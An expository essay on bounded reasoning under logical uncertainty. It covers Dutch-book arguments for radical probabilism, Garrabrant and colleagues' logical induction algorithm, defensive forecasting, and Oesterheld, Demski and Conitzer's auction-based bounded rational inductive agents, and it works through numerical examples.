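A forecaster that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 after the barometer falls is the kind that Lewis's bookmaker exploits. The radical probabilist replies that the bookmaker must know about the move in advance, because the bets he places the night before have to be on the correct side. If he places the bets from the earlier table, expecting to sell a rain ticket for $0.60 later, and the forecaster's price turns out to be $0.40, the forecaster can buy back for $0.40 a ticket it sold for $0.50. Counting the $0.08 from the small ticket on the barometer, it gains $0.18 whether or not it rains.

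Lewis's argument shows at most that an agent should not *plan* to depart from conditioning in a particular way. An agent that departs from its old conditional probabilities without having adopted a rule for doing so is not exposed to a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Bas van Fraassen.

The reply does not protect every agent that is less than fully committed to the deviant plan. If the agent gives a definite probability to carrying out the plan, the bookmaker can sometimes add a side bet that he wins if the agent does something else. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that an agent with a rule other than conditioning faces a sure loss even if the bookmaker can be wrong about what it believes. Jeffrey's defence therefore depends on the agent having no such rule.

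A person may well have no rule that fixes their later probabilities, but a computer program seems to be just such a rule. Its code and inputs determine every later probability, so a bookmaker who reads the code apparently knows the plan. Demski answers that someone can know a program without knowing its output. If the forecaster's hour of thought is a calculation with a trillion steps, the only way to learn the result may be to carry out most of them. The forecaster is committed tonight to the result of that calculation, but neither it nor a bookmaker with a similar computer can yet know what number that will be.

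This is a good answer against bookmakers who are no faster than the agent. A much faster one could run the agent's program ahead of time and bet on the result. But he could also compute digits of pi and exploit anyone who gives them a probability of 1/10, so no bounded agent is safe from him, whatever its rule for updating. The answer also fails when the agent's updates follow a pattern that is easy to spot. If the program always ends up adding 0.1 to the probability of rain after the barometer falls, a bookmaker who keeps records will find out. A bounded agent can reasonably aim to avoid exploitation by bookmakers with limited computing power, which is the standard that defines logical inductors.

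### No expected change and no endless swings

Even without a rule for updating, an agent cannot believe just anything from one day to the next. Skyrms derives one limit from tickets on the agent's own future prices. One ticket pays $1 if tomorrow's price for claim $A$ is $a$ and $A$ is true. Another pays $1 if tomorrow's price is $a$, whether or not $A$ is true. Tomorrow either both tickets are worthless, or the first is worth $a$ dollars and the second is worth $1. Today the first must therefore cost $a$ times as much as the second. Adding up over all possible prices gives

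$$P_{\text{today}}(A) = \sum_a a\,P_{\text{today}}\big(P_{\text{tomorrow}}(A) = a\big).$$

The agent may expect its probability to move a long way, but on average it must expect no net change. Suppose an agent gives the distant digit of pi a 10% chance of being 7, and expects to know by tomorrow whether the digit is odd. Its price for a ticket on 7 will then be either $0.20 or nothing, so it must put the chance of an odd digit at one half. If it says three quarters, a bookmaker buys the ticket on 7 from it for $0.10 and sells it, for $0.15, a ticket that pays $0.20 if the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, he sells the first ticket for $0.20 and pays out $0.20 on the other. If it is even, both are worthless. He keeps $0.05 either way, and he needs no knowledge of the digit. (An agent that expects a drug or a fault to distort its beliefs is a harder case, discussed below.)

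Over an unlimited number of days, the same principle rules out endless swings. Imagine that an agent's probability for some claim keeps falling below 0.4 and then climbing above 0.6. A bookmaker buys a $1 ticket whenever the price is below $0.40 and sells it once the price is above $0.60. He does not have to know when the next swing will come. Each completed round earns him at least $0.20, and if the swings stop, he is left with at most one worthless ticket that cost him less than $0.40. After $n$ rounds his profit in dollars is at least

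$$0.2\,n - 0.4.$$

He can't lose more than 40 cents, and if the swings go on forever, his winnings grow without limit. By the agent's own probabilities, trading at its prices has an expected profit of zero, so the agent must expect at most $0.4/0.2 = 2$ completed rounds. The same argument applies to any other pair of prices. The general result, which Skyrms states as "Coherence entails convergence," follows from a standard theorem of probability.

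Unlike Lewis's bookmaker, this one has no guaranteed profit. In this argument, an agent is exploitable if someone can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a fixed amount. Even an agent that conditions perfectly can be exploitable in this sense. Suppose it has two hypotheses, that the chance of rain is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, while each day's weather is really a fair coin flip. Each wet day doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and each dry day halves them. The odds keep rising and falling forever, and the bookmaker profits from every swing. Because its prior was misspecified, the agent was certain that this would not happen.

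An agent can satisfy both limits without thinking. If it gives every digit of pi a probability of 1/10 of being 7 and never calculates anything, its beliefs never swing and have no expected change. Both limits also rest on strong assumptions. For the convergence result, Skyrms assumes that the truth about every claim eventually comes out and all bets are settled. He uses a similar assumption to derive the additivity of probabilities, and he notes that without it, coherent beliefs need not obey the classical laws.

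In *Radical Probabilism*, Huttegger (2017) interprets all this more conservatively than Jeffrey's slogan suggests. For an agent that learns the truth of a factual proposition, conditioning remains the only rule that makes its earlier and later beliefs consistent. The principle of no expected change applies the same idea of consistency to simpler learners, whose information may not be expressible as an observational proposition. Huttegger argues that such learning extends the reach of a Bayesian kind of epistemology. This interpretation fits the example of the barometer in bad light well, but it fits a calculation about pi only if the agent may also doubt what it has not yet proved, as Garber's Einstein could doubt that his equations implied the orbit of Mercury.

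## Logical induction: beliefs as prices in a market of traders

A bounded reasoner can hope to be safe only from bookmakers whose computing power is also limited. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines this safety as an exact condition on a reasoner's probabilities and constructs an algorithm that meets it. A reasoner that meets the condition is called a logical inductor.

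### The criterion

On each day $n$, the reasoner gives every sentence $\phi$ of a formal language a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between zero and one dollar. This price is the reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on that day. Anyone can buy or sell a share in $\phi$ at that price, and the share is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The market is the sequence of daily price lists.

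Facts come from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains everything established by day $n$. For example, a program that searches for proofs could put in $D_n$ every sentence that has a proof of at most $n$ characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day $n$ is a formula that takes all prices up to and including that day's and returns an order for finitely many sentences. If the order is for $\xi_i$ shares in $\phi_i$, with negative numbers for sales, the day's trade is

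$$T_n = \sum_i \xi_i\,\big(\phi_i - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_i)\big).$$

Every $\xi_i$ must be a continuous function of the prices, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write down its strategy for day $n$ in time bounded by a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$.

To value shares in sentences whose truth is still unknown, Garrabrant and colleagues consider worlds. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that the deductive process has not yet found. Let $W(\cdot)$ be the value of a set of trades in world $W$. A trader exploits the market if the set of numbers

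$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader then risks only a fixed amount, while its possible winnings grow without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50. From then on, all its shares are worth a dollar in every plausible world, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day. The same kind of exploitation rules out the agent that gives every digit of pi a 10% chance of being 7 and never calculates anything. Once the process has proved that a particular digit is a 7, a trader can buy shares in that theorem for 10 cents every day.

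Valuing shares this way also gives a trader credit for shares in sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms imply "$A$ or $B$" but imply neither $A$ nor $B$. A trader buys ten shares in $A$ at 20 cents and ten in $B$ at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the process proves "$A$ or $B$", those shares are worth at least $10 in every world that remains plausible.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the criterion as a weaker form of the Dutch book condition that Ramsey, de Finetti and Lewis used. Under the classical condition, a bookmaker needs only one sure gain to exploit the reasoner, and may know any logical fact. Under the logical induction criterion, the bookmaker must be a polynomial-time algorithm and must be able to win an unlimited amount. A reasoner can therefore make any finite number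 of blunders and still satisfy the criterion. For example, a logical inductor's market would still satisfy it if all the prices for day 23 were replaced by zero.

The criterion is stricter than the Dutch book condition in one respect, though, because a trader's winnings need only be possible, not guaranteed. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, and its price sinks towards zero. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most a dollar in total. No proof will ever make these shares pay, but their total value grows without limit in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence must therefore settle above zero and, by a similar argument, below one dollar.

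### Building the market

The prices must depend on what the traders will do, and the traders respond to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circular dependence with an algorithm made up of MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader whose strategy for the day it can read. It looks for prices that the following adjustment leaves unchanged. If the trader would buy shares in a sentence, raise the price by the number of shares, and if it would sell them, lower the price in the same way, but never go above one dollar or below zero. In symbols, with $T_n(V)[\phi]$ for the number of shares in $\phi$ that the trader orders at prices $V$, the adjusted price is

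$$\max\big(0,\ \min\big(1,\ V(\phi) + T_n(V)[\phi]\big)\big).$$

The adjustment is continuous because the orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, so the adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain in any world.

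Suppose one strategy orders $0.7 - p$ shares in a sentence at price $p$, and another orders $2(0.4 - p)$. MarketMaker treats them as a single trader that orders $1.5 - 3p$ shares, which is zero at 50 cents. At that price, the first strategy buys a fifth of a share and the second sells a fifth.

The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. The trader's total gain then stays below a dollar, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

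Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of $b$ dollars. If the trader could already have lost the whole budget in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. Otherwise it multiplies the day's order by

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{\max\!\big(1,\ \text{possible loss today in } W \,/\, \text{money left in } W\big)},$$

where the minimum is over the plausible worlds. Suppose a trader with a budget of $3 is down $2 in some world, and its order for today could lose another $4 there. Budgeter cuts the order to a quarter of its size.

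TradingFirm combines the traders into one. It goes through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial, and runs each program every day for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list, and trader number $k$ starts on day $k$. Since nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget $b$, scaled down by a factor of $2^{-k-b}$:

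$$\text{TradingFirm}_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b}\, 2^{-k-b}\ \text{Budgeter}_n(b, \text{trader } k).$$

The sum is infinite, but a computer can calculate it because only the first $n$ traders are active on day $n$ and budgets above a certain size make no difference.

The full algorithm runs TradingFirm every day, and MarketMaker sets prices against it. Each copy can lose at most its budget, so all of them together can lose at most $\sum_k \sum_b 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$ dollars. If a trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would gain without limit, and so would TradingFirm, because the other copies could lose no more than $2 in total. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

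These two figures also limit what each copy can win. If trader $k$ with budget $b$ has made a profit of $G$ dollars in some plausible world, then $2^{-k-b}\,G - 2 < 1$, and therefore

$$G < 3 \times 2^{k+b}.$$

For trader number 20 with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If this trader earns five cents whenever the prices have a certain fault, the fault could occur about 126 million times before the trader reaches the limit. Most traders of interest would be much further down the list.

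### A distant digit of pi

The Ackermann function is computable and grows extremely fast. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence that the digit of pi at position $\text{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7. This sentence is easy to write down, but for all except the smallest $n$, there is no hope of calculating the digit by day $n$. Suppose that on infinitely many days the market prices that day's sentence at only 5 cents.

A trader can profit from this without knowing any of the digits. It buys a share when the price is below 6 cents, buys nothing when the price is above 8 cents, and reduces its order smoothly in between, as continuity requires. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share in total across unsettled sentences. It then waits for the deductive process to settle them before it buys again. Checking whether the process has settled a sentence may take too long to do immediately, so the trader runs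 the check for only $n$ steps on day $n$. This may delay the next purchase but does not prevent it.

The trader's 1,000 shares cost about $50 and, if about one in ten pays a dollar, bring in about $100, so the profit keeps growing. If the price were above 10 cents too often, a similar trader could profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ therefore tends to 10%, as long as the digits look random to every strategy of this kind. The exact assumption is that 7s make up a tenth of the digits in the long run in every infinite subsequence that an efficient strategy could select, even if the strategy uses the market's prices.

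A coherent Bayesian could not give this answer. The answer is temporary for each digit, since the price moves to zero or one dollar when the deductive process reaches that digit. The theorem is about the whole sequence in the limit and does not fix the price of any particular digit on a given day.

### A sentence about its own price

We can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to write an arithmetical sentence $\chi_n$ that is true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. At 75 cents the sentence is true and a buyer gains 25 cents per share, while at 85 cents it is false and a seller gains 85 cents per share. If traders could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance their orders.

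Continuous traders can't do this. A continuous trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 cents must do neither at some price in between, and MarketMaker can find a price where the combined orders balance. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 80%. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. To such a trader, the price must also look about 80% likely to fall just below 80 cents, or the trader could profit by buying or selling.

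So no logical inductor for arithmetic can compute its prices in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could run the same program, find the exact price of $\chi_n$ and place a fixed order to buy or sell. A fixed order is continuous because it does not vary with the price. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time, and by holding one share at a time it would exploit the market. A logical inductor is therefore safe only from traders that use less computing time than it does, which is a weaker guarantee than safety from every equally fast bookmaker.

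### Traders, experts and defensive forecasts

Most parts of the algorithm have a counterpart in regret minimization.

| Logical induction | Online learning | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Experts | A trader can see the combined forecast and bet on only part of it |
| Budgets and factors of $2^{-k-b}$ | Prior weights | The list of traders is infinite |
| A trader's wealth | An expert's current weight | Wealth may depend on sentences that nobody has settled |
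| Prices at which orders balance | The combined forecast | The traders respond to the price itself |
| Limit on each trader's winnings | Regret bound | The limit gives no useful rate of learning |

An expert in Hedge suffers a loss in every round, so it needs an opinion about every round, whereas a trader can specialize. For example, one trader might only compare the prices of $\phi$ and "not not $\phi$", buying the cheaper and selling the more expensive. It profits whenever the prices differ, even though it has no information about whether $\phi$ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to this specialization. Many traders that each correct one small inconsistency can produce prices that satisfy complicated logical relations, even if no trader could make good forecasts alone.

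MarketMaker is also close to an older method called defensive forecasting, which Perdomo and Recht trace to Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer in 2005. Suppose a forecaster must give a probability of rain for day $t$. Let $\Phi(x,p)$ be a list of numbers that describes a situation $x$ together with a forecast $p$ and changes continuously with $p$. The forecaster computes

$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} \big\langle \Phi(x_t,p),\, \Phi(x_s,p_s)\big\rangle\,(y_s - p_s),$$

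where $y_s$ is 1 if it rained on day $s$ and 0 otherwise, and the angle brackets measure how similar the two descriptions are. If $S_t(p)$ is positive, past forecasts in similar situations were too low on balance. The forecaster announces 100% if $S_t(1) \ge 0$ and 0% if $S_t(0) \le 0$. In all other cases $S_t$ changes sign between 0 and 1, so the forecaster finds a point where it is zero and announces that. Whatever the weather then does,

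$$(y_t - p_t)\,S_t(p_t) \le 0.$$

The left side is the profit from buying $S_t(p_t)$ shares in rain at price $p_t$. Defensive forecasting therefore does what MarketMaker does, but against one particular trader, who bets that the forecaster's past errors will continue. With a single outcome, the forecaster can find the right price by repeatedly halving an interval. MarketMaker must balance the orders for many sentences at once, which requires Brouwer's theorem and a brute-force search.

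Perdomo and Recht also derive explicit rates. If the length of $\Phi$ never exceeds $M$, the average of $\Phi(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ over $T$ days has length at most $M/\sqrt{T}$. For a suitable $\Phi$, a learner that takes the best action for each forecast has regret of at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$ against the best fixed action, where $B$ is the most that the outcome can change the loss of a fixed action. This bound also requires the loss of the learner's own action to depend continuously on the forecast. For the squared error of a rain forecast, $B$ is 1, so regret over 10,000 days is at most 283, or less than 0.03 per day.

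Garrabrant and colleagues give no comparable rate for logical inductors. One obstacle is that the deductive process may take arbitrarily long to settle a sentence, whereas the rain forecaster learns each outcome before the next forecast. They also prove that no computable function $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ can give, for every theorem $\phi$, a day after which its price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. If such a function existed, one could test whether the axioms prove a sentence $\phi$ by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof of $\phi$ and one for some $\varepsilon$ and a day after $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ on which the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or lower. If $\phi$ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price must settle below one dollar, so the second search succeeds. This procedure would decide provability in arithmetic, which no computer program can do.

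The result does not rule out good rates for restricted sets of sentences, such as those the deductive process settles quickly. In 2016, it was an open question how much more slowly an inductor must learn in order to run faster.

### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, so they hold for every logical inductor. Each proof shows that if a market lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit it. For instance, the price of every sentence must converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever, as Skyrms's bookmaker does.

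The limiting prices are also coherent, so the price of every theorem converges to one dollar. Suppose the axioms imply that two sentences can't both be true, but their prices settle at 30 cents each while the price of their disjunction settles at 50 cents. A trader can wait until the prices are close to these limits and the deductive process has proved the incompatibility, then sell one share of each sentence and buy one share of the disjunction every day. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day without risk. This is the classical Dutch book for the addition rule, except that the trader has to wait for a proof.

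A reasoner can easily get the theorems right in the limit by pricing every sentence at zero until a proof appears and at one dollar from then on. A logical inductor also learns patterns long before it could verify them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for input $n$ is to run the program, which takes $2^n$ days. The sentence "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for each $n$, and its price on day $n$ tends to one dollar. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares at a discount and wait for the proofs. The prices of the three outputs also eventually add up to about a dollar, even if nothing favours one output over another. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

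The calibration guarantee has more conditions. Suppose an efficient program can list a sequence of sentences, the axioms can settle each one, and their prices are near 80 cents infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. If the proportion has no limit, it still comes close to 80% infinitely often, but it may be far from 80% in between. For example, suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and those in each block are all true or all false depending on whether a particular, very distant digit of pi is even. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, the reasoner's record will look badly calibrated.

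Foster and Vohra's forecaster has to randomize because an opponent can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents acts like this opponent, but the logical inductor doesn't need to randomize because its calibration theorem uses tests that vary continuously with the price. Such sentences are all true when priced just below 50 cents and all false when priced at or just above it. A test with a sharp cutoff at 50 cents would reveal this, but a continuous test has to give prices just on either side of the cutoff almost the same weight.

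Defensive forecasting has the same property, and Perdomo and Recht put a number on it. Let $f$ be any weighting of forecasts with values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. A defensive forecaster that does not randomize can ensure that

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(y_t - p_t)\Big| \le \sqrt{2T}$$

for all such weightings at once. After 10,000 days the limit is about 141. If the forecaster then rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest points on a suitable grid, it also passes the sharper test, with an error of order $T^{2/3}$ at each grid point.

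Logical inductors can learn from observation as well as from proof. Add symbols $b_1, b_2, \dots$ to the language that the axioms do not mention, and let them stand for a sequence of observations, such as wet and dry days. Let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that describes the observations $x$, and let $M(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under a universal semimeasure, which is essentially Solomonoff's mixture of all computable processes. There is a constant $C > 0$ such that

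$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x) \ge C\,M(x) \quad \text{for every finite } x.$$

The total logarithmic loss of the limiting prices therefore exceeds that of Solomonoff's mixture by at most $\ln(1/C)$ on any sequence. No constant bounds the difference in the other direction, so in this sense the inductor's limit is strictly better. But the limit is uncomputable. On day $n$, an inductor has only that day's prices, which may still be far from the limit.

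Conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence $\psi$ produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus $\psi$. This covers new assumptions, but the daily price changes that come from further thought follow no such formula. Garrabrant and colleagues concede in their 2017 paper that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and they leave room for a more principled account of the individual steps. They also prove that a logical inductor has a kind of trust in its own future beliefs, which matters for the stability of goals and is discussed below.

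### Classical logic as an assumption

The proof that limiting prices are coherent relies on the criterion's definition of a plausible world, in which exactly one of $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" is true. Logical induction therefore gives no independent reason to accept classical logic, or the parts of probability theory that depend on it. An earlier draft of the theory had the same assumption built into a trading rule, which let a trader exchange equal holdings in $\phi$ and "not $\phi$" for cash. With prices of 50 and 45 cents, for example, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange the pair for a dollar. Trades like this push the two prices towards a total of one dollar.

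Sam Eisenstat has worked out, but not published, a version of logical induction that uses intuitionistic logic, in which "$\phi$ or not $\phi$" is not a general law. The prices of a sentence and its negation then need not add up to a dollar. Conditioning on "$\phi$ or not $\phi$" brings back the classical probabilities. The choice of logic probably matters little for sentences about the output of a program that is sure to stop, because the deductive process will eventually settle them. It matters more for sentences that no proof will ever settle. Skyrms made a similar point about bets that nobody ever pays out.

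A more radical idea is to start with a market in arbitrary goods and derive a logic from the trading. One good implies another if its owner could always exchange it for the other without loss. For example, a ticket that pays if tomorrow has a cloudy morning and rain implies a ticket that pays if it rains tomorrow. If no good can be worth more than a dollar, the dollar serves as "true". Selling a good short acts as negation. A seller who sets aside a dollar as security and owes a good worth $p$ has a position worth $1-p$, which is how negation works in Łukasiewicz logic, where degrees of truth range from 0 to 1. Such a market wouldn't need a separate deductive process, because a trader rich enough to hold a price at one dollar would have the same effect as a proof. So far this is only a sketch, with no theorems comparable to those for logical inductors.

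### Cost, and the choice of what to think about

The algorithm is impractical. TradingFirm runs through every efficient trader in an arbitrary order, and MarketMaker searches by brute force for prices that balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They compare logical induction with Solomonoff's theory, which is also impractical but resembles usable methods that combine many forecasters. One could, for example, restrict the traders to those that run in linear time and use standard optimization methods to find approximate prices. The resulting inductor would be faster but would miss more patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues had not tested whether such a system would reason well about logic.

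The same blind search limits what logical induction can contribute to solving the problem of old evidence. The hard part for Einstein was finding a theory that fitted Mercury's orbit, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm finds new "theories" only by going through all efficient ways of detecting patterns. A trader can be a program that analyzes old data before it bets, so old evidence influences later prices. But a trader that joins on day 1,000 starts with a tiny stake set by its place on the list, no matter how well its pattern would have predicted the first 999 days.

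Even a fast logical inductor would have no way to concentrate on a question that matters. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't tell it to spend its time on sentences that might help prove or refute the conjecture. A bounded agent constantly has to choose what to think about, and that choice is itself a decision about how to act. A forecaster with one evening to think should spend it on tomorrow's rain rather than the digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate decision-making algorithm could consult a partly trained inductor about which facts are likely to be relevant, and sometimes decide to train it further, but they call this idea "purely speculative".

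## From beliefs to decisions: agents that test hypotheses by their promises

A logical inductor produces probabilities, but an agent also has to choose. Using the inductor to estimate each option's expected payoff and then choosing the option with the highest estimate fails. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out why.

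Suppose an agent finds two boxes on its table every day, one with $5 and one with $10, and sees only the contents of the box it opens. A bet on the $10 box has to be conditional on opening it, so the market refunds the bet if the agent opens the other one. If a very rich trader bets that the $10 box is empty, the agent believes the market and opens the $5 box. The trader gets its money back and can place the same bet the next day, so the agent may go on taking $5 forever, even though no trader can exploit its prices.

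Human forecasters create the same difficulty. If nobody tries an option because a forecaster wrongly predicted that it would be a disaster, nobody discovers the error. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the scoring rule treats all actions alike, no decision maker can reliably use such forecasts to find and take the best action without randomizing. Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that rewarding only honest forecasts requires giving every action some chance of being chosen. As *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, the decision maker must then sometimes choose actions that the forecasts rate as inferior. Chen and colleagues also describe how to avoid this by asking a single expert to recommend an action. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory relies on recommendations too, but each one comes with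 a promised reward.

### The criterion

On day $t$ the agent chooses one of a finite set of options and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. The agent aims only for that day's reward. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld gives the example of a blue box that gives a high reward today but lowers rewards for the next thousand days. In the basic theory, the agent should learn to choose the box anyway.

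The agent announces an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get along with its choice. A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward $h_t$ for taking it. The set of hypotheses might contain, for example, every program whose running time on day $t$ is at most proportional to $t^2$. A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, must meet two requirements relative to the set of hypotheses.

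It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)\ \le\ 0.$$

It must also "cover" every hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis on day $t$ if $h_t > e_t$, that is, if the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to get. A test set $M$ for the hypothesis consists of days on which the agent took the recommended option. The record of the hypothesis on these tests is

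$$\ell_T = \sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t).$$

The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis on only finitely many days, or if the record on the days of rejection falls without limit. An agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis therefore needs evidence of broken promises, which it can get only by doing what the hypothesis recommends.

Neither requirement achieves much alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and an agent that always estimates 1 never rejects anything. An agent meets both requirements only if its estimates keep up with every hypothesis that keeps its promises, and its rewards keep up with its estimates.

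Oesterheld and colleagues explain that biased testing can mislead an agent that ignores promises and follows whichever policy has earned the most when tested. Suppose the agent picks a number each day and receives it as a reward. The options are 0.2 and 0.4 on odd days, and 0.6 and 0.9 on even days. One policy always picks the larger number, while a worse policy picks the smallest number above one half when there is one. If the agent tests the better policy only on odd days and the worse one only on even days, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. Promises prevent this mistake because the better policy can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days and deliver those rewards every time. Testing at random would also work, but only if nothing in the environment can predict the random numbers.

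### A digit of pi or a sure payment

Suppose on day $t$ the agent can take either a sure payment or a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi at position $2^t$ is 1, and nothing otherwise. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. The only recommendation from classical Bayesian theory is to calculate the digit, which soon becomes impossible. Assume the digits look like fair coin flips to anyone with the agent's computing power, and consider three hypotheses.

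| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Average change in record per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sure payment | 0.3 or 0.6 | 0 |
| Modest | Bet on the digit | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Inflated | Bet on the digit | 0.90 | −0.41 + 0.01 = −0.40 |

The safe hypothesis always has a record of exactly zero, so the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. From some day on, the agent's estimate is at least 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the sure payment. The modest hypothesis's record rises without limit if the agent keeps testing it, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49 every day. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. A promise of exactly 0.5 is less useful, because its record would fluctuate and the agent could reject it during ever deeper losing streaks. The agent may reject the inflated hypothesis forever, provided it keeps testing it.

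In the long run, the estimates therefore average at least $(0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55$, and the rewards must too. Always taking the sure payment earns only 0.45 on average, and always betting earns 0.50. The agent can reach 0.55 only if, on all but a vanishing fraction of days, it bets when the sure payment is 0.3 and takes the payment when it is 0.6.

### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis $i$ has some wealth $w_t(i)$, which starts at zero, and bids whichever is smaller, its promise or its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its own estimate $e_t$. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so its wealth changes by $r_t - e_t$. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example

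$$A(t,i) = \frac{1}{t\,i^2} \quad \text{for } i < t,$$

and nothing before then. The total paid out per day shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

Suppose the sure payment is 0.3 and the safe, modest and inflated hypotheses have wealth of 2, 1.2 and 0.25. They bid 0.3, 0.49 and 0.25, so the modest hypothesis wins and the agent bets on the digit. The modest hypothesis ends the day with 1.71 if the digit is 1 and 0.71 if it is 0, plus its allowance. The inflated hypothesis can't win an auction until its allowance has built up. If its first bet then succeeds, it can bid up to 0.9 for a gamble worth 0.5, so it soon loses its money again.

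The auction works because, whenever the agent overestimates, the winning hypothesis loses the same amount of money. No hypothesis can go into debt, so total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. With the allowance above, that limit is about 16 over 10,000 days, or 0.0016 per day.

To prove coverage, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often but stops testing it. The hypothesis's allowance would accumulate until its wealth exceeded 1. It could then bid its full promise and would win the next time that promise exceeded every other bid, so the agent cannot have stopped testing it. Whenever the agent rejects a hypothesis, that hypothesis's wealth must be less than its promise, which is at most 1. A hypothesis rejected infinitely often has therefore lost nearly all of an ever-growing allowance, so its record falls without limit.

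The auction adds little computation beyond running the hypotheses, because the agent only has to find the largest of a list of bids, whereas a logical inductor must search for prices that balance many traders' orders. If the hypotheses run in quadratic time, the agent's running time need only grow slightly faster than that. But a BRIA that covers all quadratic-time hypotheses cannot run in quadratic time, except in trivial cases. If it did, some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent was not going to take and promise 1. The agent would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without ever testing it.

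### What the agent is guaranteed to earn

Suppose that each day an efficient program can pick out an option and a reward $L_t$ that the option is certain to pay at least. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA then earns at least the average of $L_t$ in the long run:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t - L_t)\ \ge\ 0.$$

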